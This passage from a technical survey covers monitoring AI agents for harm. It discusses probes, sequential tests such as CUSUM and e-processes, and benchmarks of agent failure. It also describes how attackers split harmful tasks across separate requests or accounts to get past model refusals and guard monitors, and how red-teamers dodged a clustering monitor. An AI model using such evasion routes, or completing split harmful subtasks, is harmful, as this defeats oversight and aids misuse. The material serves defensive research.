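The decline seems to come largely from the switches. In a separate analysis, probes on Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of about 0.9 on files whose last stated value was still correct, but only 0.54 to 0.61 on files whose value had since changed. When Mouseli and Moayedi asked the model itself whether a file was locked, its answers had an AUROC of 0.99 for unchanged files and 0.28 for changed ones, so it usually gave the old value. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the AUROC for changed files rose to 0.77. For a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, that figure was 0.56 with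 or without reasoning.

All the information stayed in the context in this experiment. Qwen3-8B apparently didn't compute the current state until the task required it, so the probes could detect little before then. Similarly, in the payroll example, both totals could be in the context without any activation representing the difference between them. A probe might do better after the model has reasoned about its next action, but a text monitor could then read that reasoning too.

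A correct representation doesn't guarantee a safe action either. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B an accurate table of the locks just before it issued a command, the model could report the locks almost perfectly, yet 32 of its 101 attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. In another test, a probe read the lock almost perfectly from the activations, but the model hardly used the information the probe had found. Changing the activations along the probe's direction had at most 2% of the effect on the model's answer that changing all of them had.

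Replaying the log is clearly the better monitor for a file system with known rules. Harm in ordinary language has no such rules, so probes remain of interest there. The locks are also a much simpler state than a user's intentions, and the two models are small, so the exact accuracies may not carry over to larger systems.

### Predicting that a run will fail

Researchers have more data on agents that fail at their tasks than on agents that cause harm. In both cases, the monitor's task is to predict the outcome of a whole run from activations partway through it.

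*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a test of this can mislead. In its example, the same agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the harder task the same high risk score and every attempt at the easier one the same low score has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. But its AUROC within either task is only 0.50, because it uses no information from the runs themselves and so can't distinguish attempts that will fail from those that will succeed.

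The team then tested probes on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using ten attempts at each of 500 programming tasks. They read activations after one, three, five and ten turns. Among runs of the same task, the probes did no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. A predictor based only on the length of the run so far beat the best Laguna probe when runs from different tasks were pooled, but it was also no better than chance within a task.

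The activations encoded the length of a run almost exactly, and the probes could identify which software project the agent was working on. A probe could also detect the outcome when the researchers planted a signal for it. But early in a run, the probes detected little sign of whether it would fail, perhaps because the decisive mistake hadn't happened yet. The Laguna test ruled out an AUROC above about 0.55, but not a smaller effect.

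Failures were easier to predict later in a run. In a large set of runs by Llama 3 models, the AUROC of predictors based on the agent's behaviour rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, measured within the same task. Failures of more capable agents were generally harder to predict.

A harm monitor can have the same weakness if its test set draws harmful and harmless runs from different tasks. Recognising the task may be enough to catch a user whose project is harmful, but not a model that completes a task honestly in most runs and sabotages it in a few, because the task is the same in every run. To test whether a monitor can detect this kind of sabotage, researchers have to compare honest and sabotaged runs of the same task.

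Evidence from mathematics also suggests that activations predict errors better as the errors take effect. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, probed activations from a Llama 3.1 model to predict whether its solutions to school-level word problems would be correct. The average AUROC was about 0.63 with activations from the first steps and 0.83 with activations from just before the answer, where the best layer reached 0.87. The model solved each problem only once, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise hard problems, but difficulty that was apparent from the start can't easily explain the later improvement.

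### Locating the step that went wrong

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that reads the transcript of a failed run represents which step caused the failure. They used two datasets, with averages of 9 and 29 steps per transcript. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of each step and took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

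Across seven open models, the probes identified the correct step in 37% to 48% of the short transcripts. Asking the same models directly identified it in only 11% to 24%, even with the best prompt for each model. On the long transcripts, the probes identified it in 18% to 29% and direct questions in 4% to 18%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap because the activations contain information about the failure that the model doesn't include in its answer.

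The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples from the benchmark and the prompted models were not. Judging by the percentages, the test sets also contained only 63 short and 28 long transcripts. Much larger models did better from the text alone. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52% of the short transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of the long ones. The probes use activations from models with at most seven billion parameters, so they may be a way to pick out steps for a stronger model to check with little compute.

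A monitor could compute each score during the run. But these scores rank the steps of a run already known to have failed. They don't show that a probe could distinguish a failing run from a successful one, which is the harder task that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested.

### Finding the cause of a miss

After a probe misses a harm, a developer can check the log to see whether the earlier steps were still in the context when the harm occurred. If summarization had removed them, retraining the probe won't help, and the monitor needs its own record of the run.

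If the steps were still there, the developer can train a new probe on whole conversations, with harmless ones of similar length and subject for comparison. If the new probe succeeds, the old one had the wrong training examples. If it fails, separate probes can test whether the model represents the individual facts, such as the two payroll totals. If those probes succeed, the model represents the facts but probably doesn't represent their combination as harmful. If they also fail, the information may be absent, or the model may encode it in a form too complicated for a linear probe to detect.

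Bullwinkel and colleagues did not retrain their probes on gradual conversations, so the cause of the errors in their study is still unknown. The near-perfect detection in *Representation Transitions* suggests that the training examples may have caused them, but that paper used different attacks. Training a probe on some Crescendo conversations, then testing it on others and on long harmless discussions of the same subjects, could show whether the model's activations differ between the two.

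## Adding up evidence over the steps of a trajectory

A probe that scores every step of a run produces a long series of numbers, but the monitor has to reach one verdict. The simplest approach is to raise an alarm as soon as any step passes a threshold. Suppose that threshold gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 200 steps is

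1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

so the monitor flags 87% of harmless runs. Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem. In practice, the scores within a run tend to rise and fall together, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs, but there are still two per run on average.

A better monitor uses a formula, called an aggregation rule, to combine many scores into one risk value, and sets its threshold for the whole run. The best formula depends on how harm changes the scores. To compare the common formulas, suppose a probe's score at each step of a harmless run is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that harm raises the mean to 0.3. A monitor that judges a single step with a 1% false-alarm rate needs a threshold of 2.33, which a harmful step exceeds only 2% of the time.

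### The maximum and the mean

The maximum rule flags a run if its highest score passes a threshold c, and the mean rule flags it if the average does:

max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) > c

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n > c

If a run has 100 independent steps, the maximum rule needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per step to flag only 1% of harmless runs, which puts the threshold at 3.72. A shift of 0.3 rarely lifts a score that high, so the rule catches just 3% of harmful runs. Averaging works much better because the random variation mostly cancels. The mean of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a shift of 0.3 is three standard deviations, and the mean rule catches 75% of harmful runs.

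If the harm instead appears at a single step and raises its score by 5, the maximum rule is far better:

| Rule (1% false alarms per run) | Every step shifts by 0.3 | One step in 100 shifts by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3% | 90% |
| Mean | 75% | 3% |
| Both, each with half the false alarms | 67% | 87% |

In general, if k of the n steps shift by d, the mean moves by k·d/√n of its own standard deviations, which is 3 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The maximum suits rare, strong signals because harmless steps can't dilute them. For example, an agent that logs in with stolen passwords may produce one very high score. The sum or mean suits frequent, weak signals, such as those from a user who slowly steers a conversation and may raise many scores a little. A developer who doesn't know which to expect can run both rules with a modest loss of recall.

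### Correlation between steps

The 75% depends heavily on the steps being independent, which they usually aren't. Each step's activations depend on much of the same context, so a harmless run about explosives in mining might get slightly raised scores from beginning to end. If any two steps have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is

(1 + (n − 1)·ρ) / n

With 100 steps and a correlation of only 0.1 between steps, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.33, compared with 0.1 for independent steps. The harmful shift of 0.3 is then less than one standard deviation, and recall at a 1% false alarm rate falls from 75% to about 8%. More steps hardly help, because averaging doesn't remove the part of the score that all the steps share. Recall would still be about 8% in an endless run. If the developer wrongly assumes independence and keeps the old threshold, the monitor flags 24% of harmless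 runs instead of 1%.

Correlation between steps reduces detection less if it fades as the steps get further apart. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.1, steps two apart 0.01, and so on, the mean rule still catches 65% of harmful runs. A developer therefore needs to know whether whole runs differ from each other, which the correlation between neighbouring steps doesn't show.

A monitor can sometimes cancel the shared part by comparing a run with itself. Suppose a run with a correlation of 0.1 between all steps turns harmful halfway through its 100 steps. Using the overall mean catches 3% of such runs, while using the difference between the two halves catches 23%. This only works if the run starts out harmless and the monitor has a good estimate of when it changed.

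### Deciding before the run ends

A monitor that waits for the last step can't prevent anything, so it needs a rule that it can check as the run goes on. Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for this kind of problem. At each step, the test takes the logarithm of how much more likely the score is in a harmful run than in a harmless one. In the example this is

ℓₜ = 0.3·xₜ − 0.045

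On average it is +0.045 in a harmful run and −0.045 in a harmless one. The test adds these values up and stops when the total reaches one of two boundaries. With a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, it

- flags the run if ℓ₁ + … + ℓₜ ≥ ln((1 − β)/α)
- clears the run if ℓ₁ + … + ℓₜ ≤ ln(β/(1 − α))

With both error rates at 1%, the boundaries are about +4.6 and −4.6. A harmful run adds 0.045 to the total per step, so the test needs roughly 100 independent steps on average. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 241.

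Wald's test requires the developer to know how scores are distributed in both harmless and harmful runs, and simply adding the logarithms is valid only if the steps are independent. The test also assumes that a run is either harmful from the start or never harmful. It ends once it has cleared a run, so an agent that behaves well for long enough can then cause harm without the test detecting it.

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule, which E. S. Page published in 1954, is for runs that change partway through:

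Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), starting from C₀ = 0

The monitor raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold h. If a run is harmless for 150 steps, an ordinary running total falls to about −6.75 and then takes 150 harmful steps on average to return to zero. CUSUM never goes below zero, so a long harmless start doesn't delay the detection of later harm.

CUSUM doesn't need a fixed starting point, but it otherwise has the same requirements as Wald's test and offers a weaker guarantee. It controls the average time between false alarms, and on a harmless run that never ends it will eventually raise one. In the example, a threshold that gives one false alarm per 20,000 harmless steps flags about 1% of harmless 200-step runs. By a standard approximation, CUSUM needs about 130 harmful steps to raise an alarm at that threshold, so an agent that turns harmful 50 steps before the end would usually finish before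 the alarm.

### E-processes

An e-process is a running score that the monitor can check as often as it likes without raising the false-alarm rate above a chosen limit. It never goes below zero, and its average over harmless runs is at most 1 no matter when the monitor decides to stop. It works like a gambler's fortune. The gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets on the run being harmful, at odds that are fair if it is harmless. In a harmless run the gambler can't expect to profit, so a large fortune is evidence of harm. Ville's inequality makes this exact. For an e-process M,

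P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at any step t) ≤ α

in harmless runs. A monitor that raises an alarm when M reaches 100 will therefore flag at most 1% of them, however long they are.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use this idea to monitor AI agents. Their score is the likelihood ratio of everything seen so far:

Mₜ = p(x₁, …, xₜ if the run is bad) / p(x₁, …, xₜ if the run is good)

If both likelihoods are exact, this is an e-process, and on harmful runs its logarithm grows faster on average than that of any other e-process. With independent steps, M is Wald's running total without the logarithm, and the monitor has no boundary for clearing a run. In the 0.3 example, M takes about 102 steps on average to reach 100. When runs last exactly 100 steps, the monitor catches about 58% of harmful runs, compared with 75% for the mean rule, but it can intervene at any point.

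Ville's inequality holds even if the steps depend on each other, as long as the likelihoods account for that dependence. If every pair of steps has a correlation of 0.1 and the developer multiplies the single-step likelihood ratios as if the steps were independent, the product is above 100 at step 100 in about 18% of harmless runs. The correct ratio reaches 100 in at most 1% of harmless runs, but it also does so in fewer than one harmful run in 100,000, because the variation shared between steps leaves so little evidence. In this case, the limit of 1/α, which is 100, is much stricter than a 1% false-alarm rate requires.

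### Setting the threshold from whole runs

Nobody knows the exact likelihoods for a real agent, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate them and set the threshold from data. They record the highest running score in each of a set of good runs, then choose a threshold high enough that, with probability 1 − δ, it will flag at most a share α of future good runs. Each run counts as one observation, so correlation between its steps doesn't invalidate the guarantee. The method also works for any running score, including a plain maximum or CUSUM.

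It does need enough good runs:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 299 good runs in the calibration set, and guaranteeing 0.1% requires at least 2,995. Large services need very low false-alarm rates because harm is rare in real traffic. The guarantee assumes that future good runs resemble those in the calibration set, which may change when people start using an agent in new ways.

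Sadhuka and colleagues apply this to scores from a separate "verifier" model that judges each action. Their system, e-valuator, predicts wrong final answers rather than harm. They report that, across six datasets and three agents, it caught more failing runs and controlled false alarms better than simpler uses of the same scores. It also stopped failing runs earlier. On one dataset, it kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

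E-valuator did less well in a later comparison. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested it against a single calibrated threshold that raises an alarm the first time any score crosses it. On solutions to maths problems, the simple threshold caught about as many errors as the version of e-valuator with a calibrated threshold, and caught them earlier, after about half the steps. Another version of e-valuator exceeded its target false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% when the solutions came from a small Mistral model. Ville's inequality doesn't guarantee the false-alarm rate when the estimated likelihoods are wrong.

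The difference in speed may be partly an artefact. Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the errors each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches some difficult cases late will look slower. The verifier also read everything written so far before giving each score, so a single late score could already reflect evidence from many steps. This gave the simple threshold an advantage that it lacks in the 0.3 example.

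The quality of the scores mattered more than the rule. On harmful content, the monitors caught almost every case when they used a verifier trained for the task. With the more general Llama Guard, they caught less than 80% on another dataset of conversations. Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no separate verifier, the lowest probability the model gave to any token it wrote in a step. At a permitted false-alarm rate of 30%, this caught about half of the maths errors, compared with over 90% for the external verifier. A probe on the model's activations can draw on much more information about its computation than token probabilities provide.

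### Probe scores during a chain of reasoning

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can predict a harmful reply while the model is still reasoning. The experiments used seven open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The steps here are the tokens of one chain of reasoning, not the actions of an agent.

Their probe turns the activations at each token i into a shorter list of numbers, zᵢ. At token t it keeps the highest value so far in each position of the list:

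zₜ (pooled) = max over i ≤ t of zᵢ

A final layer turns this list into a probability of harm. The pooled numbers can only rise, but the final layer may give some of them negative weights, so the probability can also fall. The researchers call the resulting series of probabilities a probe trajectory.

Combining tokens predicted harmful replies much better than using the last token alone. Averaged over the seven models and four kinds of training data, the AUROC was 0.925 with the maximum, 0.913 with the mean and 0.720 with the last token. The last-token score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so an alarm based on it would depend largely on which token the monitor used. Three other language models that read the reasoning text reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.88. The probes had training examples for this task, which may explain part of their lead. When the reasoning looked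 safe but the reply was harmful, which is where monitoring the text fails, the probes caught only about 40% of cases at a 5% false-alarm rate.

The team then trained a second classifier on the shape of the whole trajectory, such as its trend, its variability and where it settles. This helped most when the original probe did badly on a new dataset. In the 34 combinations of model and data where the probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the second classifier raised it by 0.217 on average. Some of that gain may have little to do with how the score changes over time. On one dataset, the probe for a Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.31, so it usually ranked harmless cases above harmful ones. Reversing its scores would have given 0.69, and a second classifier trained on new labels can learn this reversal. But the trajectory classifier reached 0.93 there after training on data of the same kind, so reversal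 can't explain all of the improvement.

The same method also predicts wrong answers to maths problems, though less accurately. The trajectory classifier predicted these errors almost as accurately after 5% of the reasoning as at the end. But its predictions of harmful replies kept improving as the model reasoned further, so an early alarm for harm would rely on weaker evidence.

### Risk as an evolving state

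*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole agent runs to predict harm. The system gives the transcript to a separate "observer" model, either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B, and reads the observer's activations at each of the agent's actions, rather than the agent's own activations. It can therefore monitor an agent whose weights are secret, but it has no access to information that is in the agent's activations but not in the transcript.

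TRACES first compares each action's activations with eight learned patterns. One of these often appears when a tool returns irrelevant pages and the agent carries on regardless. A small recurrent network then reads the results in order, including how much they changed since the last action. It updates an internal state and estimates

qₜ = P(the whole run is unsafe, given steps 1 to t)

Unlike the mean or CUSUM, the network learns from examples how to combine the evidence, and it can treat the same action differently depending on what came before. The training data only needs a label for each whole run, marking it as safe or unsafe. In an unsafe run, the training puts little weight on early steps and more on later ones, so the network doesn't have to classify a harmless beginning as dangerous.

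One of the test sets is *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 agent runs, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, with an average of nine turns. Language models wrote the runs and simulated the tools, and five people checked the results. In some runs, a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later.

The strongest baseline for early warning on this set was AgentDoG, a language model fine-tuned to judge the text of agent runs. The Qwen version of TRACES ranked unfinished runs better, with an AUROC of 0.822 against AgentDoG's 0.629, averaged over measurements after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each run. But AgentDoG raised an alarm before the end in 54.5% of unsafe runs, and TRACES in 47.5%. The test set has about 100 unsafe runs, so the difference is about seven runs.

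An early detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Qwen3-4B, another baseline, judged every complete run unsafe and gave an early alarm in 53.7% of the unsafe runs, although its ranking was no better than chance. The ranking is better evidence for TRACES than the early detection rate, but an operator can't infer from it what recall to expect at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Learning the order of the steps helped the system flag more unsafe runs early, but did less to improve how well it ranked unsafe runs above safe ones. The researchers built a version of the Llama system that scored each step separately and combined the highest scores. Its average AUROC on unfinished runs was 0.761, close to the full system's 0.779. It gave early alarms in 23% of unsafe runs, compared with 41% for the full system, but 96% of its early alarms were correct, compared with 76% of the full system's.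 This resembles the choice between the maximum and the mean, since a rule based on the highest-scoring steps misses harm that builds up gradually.

TRACES was also much less accurate on unfamiliar data. On a set of security-related runs, the Qwen version had an average AUROC of 0.969 after training on runs from the same set, but 0.697 after training on ATBench. TRACES may partly be learning how risk appears in each dataset, which would make its scores hard to rely on when an agent does new kinds of work.

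### Conformal probing of an agent's steps

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, read the agent's own activations. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to do tasks in two text-based simulations, ScienceWorld (school-level experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores). Their probes predict whether a run will succeed or fail at its task, not whether it is harmful.

Training such probes requires a label for every step. The researchers let the agent finish the task several times from each step and averaged the rewards. They turned the averages into labels with conformal prediction, a method that compares a new case with a set of known ones. Suppose there are 99 known successful steps, and only four have an average reward as low as the new step's. The p-value for success is then (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. Because this is below 0.1, the step gets the label "failure" if the corresponding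 p-value for failure is 0.1 or more.

The method mislabels at most 10% of steps in each direction, provided the new steps come from the same distribution as the known ones. This guarantee applies only to the labels, not to how often the probe is wrong or to false alarms over a whole run.

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each layer and step, and reported results for four of the 32 layers. On familiar ScienceWorld tasks, accuracy was between 83% and 100% from step 2 to step 10. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, it was at least 92% up to step 6 and mostly between 73% and 80% from step 7 to step 9. In ALFWorld, it was 95% at step 2 but between 60% and 90% from step 3 on.

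A warning at step 2 would be very early, but these figures probably overstate what a monitor could do. Steps that fit both labels or neither get no label, which removes many of the difficult cases. The ALFWorld accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 test cases per step. Kaur and colleagues give no comparison with a monitor that reads the text or one that knows only the task. A probe could do well at step 2 just by recognising a difficult task, the same problem that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found with programming agents. Since the probes judge each step separately, a developer would still need one of the rules above to judge the whole run.

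### Finding the risky step

A monitor's scores can give strong evidence that a run is harmful without showing where the harm is. In the 0.3 example, averaging the scores of 100 independent steps catches most harmful runs. If only some of the steps had shifted, a harmful step would score higher than a harmless one just 58% of the time. Locating the harm matters because an operator may want to undo one action or restart the agent from the point before it went wrong.

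*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with monitors that read text. The benchmark has 596 agent runs averaging 24 steps. Nobody attacks the agent in these runs, and the danger comes from its own mistakes, such as sending private notes to the wrong person because it didn't confirm the recipient. The main test used 536 synthetic runs. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and combine the share of risky cases a monitor finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

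| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the run is unsafe | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the risky steps | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Find them and name one of 5 types of failure | 45.9 | 81.6 |
| Find them and name one of 12 types of failure | 36.1 | 73.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score of the 13 general-purpose models at judging whole runs. The first row averages the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs, so it isn't on quite the same scale as the others, and the comparison with people is more informative. People scored almost the same at judging a run and at finding its risky steps, while the model scored 21 points lower at finding the steps. The step-finding test was lenient, since an answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct. The people had trained with the team that labelled the runs, so their scores are closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary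 reviewer would achieve.

ATBench doesn't label individual steps, so it can't measure how well a monitor locates harm, but it does test whether a monitor can explain what went wrong. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 76.7 at recognising unsafe runs. It identified the source of the risk from eight options in 33.6% of them, and the type of failure from 14 options in 13.5%. Some of these categories overlap, and human annotators agreed on the type of failure only 67.3% of the time. A much smaller model trained on similar runs did better, with 46.8% and 16.5%, so GPT-5.4's low scores may be partly due to unfamiliarity with the categories.

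Wang and colleagues also tested monitors on runs still in progress. They cut each unsafe run just after its first risky action and mixed the shortened runs with unfinished safe ones. The best score was 64.4, and the stronger models tended to call unfinished runs safe. Later events in a complete run can show that an earlier action was dangerous, but by then the private notes may already have reached the wrong person.

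## Tasks split over requests that share no context

Adding up scores over a run only works if the scores belong together. When someone splits a task over separate requests and combines the answers on their own computer, the monitor has to identify the related requests before it can add up their scores.

Attackers already split tasks in this way. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against thirty targets around the world. A program outside the model divided the operation into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive work. Anthropic later identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

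Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* (August 2026) draws on prompt logs that criminals left on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Some of the criminals spread risky work over several sessions and files. The operators of one toolkit, Hephaestus, divided whole attacks among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, without giving any agent the full aim. The toolkit broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and the researchers found almost no sign that the models had resisted.

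The logs come only from people careless enough to leave them, so they can't show how common task splitting is. Many of these criminals also didn't need to split tasks, because often they only had to claim that they owned the system they were attacking.

### How much splitting helps an attacker

To measure the benefit of splitting, researchers need tasks that a strong model refuses and a weak model can't do. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 multiple-choice biology questions that met both conditions. A weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answered them with a strong model's help, much as in Glukhov and colleagues' 2024 experiment. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

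| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting helped most where the model's own refusals were strongest. Jailbreaks worked better on Gemini, which answered many of the questions anyway. There are only 50 questions, and "correct" means several strong models agreed on the answer, so small differences in the table mean little.

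Some of the parts were also suspicious on their own. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the parts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. A provider that could link the parts its model did not answer to one user would have a long series of suspicious requests to examine.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) designed harmful tasks from the start to split into more innocent parts. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 of these tasks for agents that use tools such as databases and file storage. Each task is a graph of steps that depend on one another, and a language model split it into three to nine subtasks, six on average. Three guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe text, judged the subtasks one at a time and rated 97% of them benign on average. Human judgements of 150 subtasks matched those of each guard model at least 94% of the time.

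The agents received each subtask with an empty conversation history. Six of the seven refused between 88% and 96% of the tasks when they received them whole, but between 6% and 17% when they received them in parts. Their completion rates rose from at most 3% to between 43% and 68%. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in using the tools, not refusals. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than smaller models from the same companies, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking.

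Even if a guard model rates 97% of subtasks benign, it flags at least one subtask in about 17% of six-part tasks, assuming its flags are independent. The subtasks also ran in the same environment, where one could leave a file for the next to use, and a monitor could use such files to link them. It would not have that link if someone combined the answers on paper.

### When an alarm comes in time

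An alarm is of little use after the model has sent its last answer, and an alarm on the first request may have no evidence to support it. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window that begins when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends with the action that completes the aim. In their benchmark's phishing example, an alarm counts at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the deceptive email, but would be too early at message 1 and too late at message 71.

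At the benchmark's 10% false-alarm rate, most of the monitors flagged at least 78% of the split tasks at some point, but only 14% to 50% of the tasks got their first flag inside the window. Nearly all the other first flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. These results use the thresholds that performed best on the test data. Fixing the thresholds beforehand lowered the share of tasks first flagged inside the window by about 12 percentage points on average for the main monitor model.

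An early flag on a real attack may still prevent harm, so counting it as a failure is strict. But an early flag can interrupt an agent that was about to refuse. When the researchers replaced the agent's first harmful step with a refusal, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations with most models.

Each of the benchmark's split tasks takes place in one conversation, so these results don't show how well monitors would work when the contexts are separate. The timing problem is harder across separate contexts. In the payroll example, neither instance ever commits to anything harmful, so neither conversation has a harm window. A monitor can't link the two questions until the second one arrives, and it has to respond before the second answer goes out.

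### Linking requests step by step

Requests are easiest to link when one person sends them all from one account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tried a monitor that reads an account's latest requests, but an attacker can push harmful requests out of its view by sending many harmless ones. They then selected the 30 most suspicious requests from the account's whole history and had a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUROC rose from 0.71 for judging single requests to 0.86 for judging users. Harmless filler requests still raised the false-alarm rate.

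This fails if the attacker changes accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues therefore built a monitor that compares requests from all accounts as they arrive. Monitors that keep information from earlier requests are called stateful. For each new request, this one takes the following steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the current context and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A separate embedding model turns the context into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
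3. The system compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of similar earlier contexts. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
4. It stores the context and its score in the cluster, and removes duplicates.
5. If the request is suspicious in itself, or the cluster has built up enough evidence, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier contexts and decides whether to block it.

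A cluster has enough evidence when its k highest scores add up to more than a threshold θ:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > θ

It must also contain k earlier contexts above a minimum score. This rule is a compromise between using the maximum score and using the sum, since several moderate scores can trigger a review but many very low ones can't. The system compares each request with cluster centres instead of every stored conversation, which adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

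The researchers tested it on attacks they built themselves. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, planned how to solve hacking exercises and gave parts of the work to instances of GPT-5.2, which had no access to the overall aim. On its own, the planner solved none of the exercises, but with this help it solved 37% to 40%. The researchers then mixed the instances' conversations with harmless ones.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
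|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |

The improvement is modest, and both monitors caught less as harmless traffic grew. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its harmful requests, but blocking one request may not stop a persistent attacker.

### Wrong splits and wrong merges

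Suppose the review threshold θ is 1.5 and an attacker sends six requests that each score 0.3. In one cluster they add up to 1.8 and trigger a review. If the system wrongly splits them into two clusters of three, each cluster totals only 0.9 and neither triggers a review. But six students with similar homework could also send requests that score 0.3 each. If the system wrongly merges these into one cluster, it may block one student because of what the others asked. A stricter standard for joining a cluster reduces wrong merges but produces more wrong splits.

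Both errors appeared when six people with full access to the monitor's workings spent two months attacking it. They could spread one attack over neighbouring clusters and delay the review by renaming files or using different vocabulary. Ambiguous requests also stayed in the clusters for too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with several related clusters and showing the judge only the most suspicious contexts.

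In the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly caught many ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak under different accounts. Attackers leave this pattern only if they have to try repeatedly, so someone whose innocent-looking requests all succeed the first time leaves fewer traces.

### When the service can't tell who combines the answers

Even a perfect clustering of requests by subject wouldn't show which ones come from the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example through an account or a payment method. An access coalition is whoever receives and combines the answers. One attacker can control many linkable groups that the service cannot connect to each other.

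The paper considers an ideal defender with unlimited computing power. This defender has the full history of requests and knows every linkable group and exactly what each request would provide. The only thing it doesn't know is who belongs to each access coalition. If three requests from three accounts together complete a harmful task, one attacker may have sent them all, or three strangers may each have sent one. The defender sees the same record in both cases, so it has to act the same way.

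The ideal defender can still stop an attack by blocking one part that the task needs, but honest users who want the same thing lose it too. Suppose a task needs three parts, which 10, 25 and 40 honest users also request. The cheapest defence is to block the first part for everyone, at a cost of 10 false blocks. If the service can afford only five, it can flip a coin to decide whether to block, and the attack then succeeds half the time. In general, the lowest attack success rate the defender can guarantee is

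1 − B/D, or zero if B is larger than D

where B is the expected number of false blocks the service accepts. D is found by taking the number of honest requests for each task's least-requested part, then adding these numbers up over all tasks. The formula applies if the attacker makes one attempt at each part and nothing in the record sets the attacker's requests apart from honest ones.

The researchers tested the theory on 91 programming tasks that models refuse, which require 365 separate operations, and 11,393 benign requests for the same operations. In this set D is 1,998, so stopping every attack means blocking 17.5% of the benign requests. A service that blocks at most 1% of them, about 114 requests, can't reduce the attack success rate below 94%.

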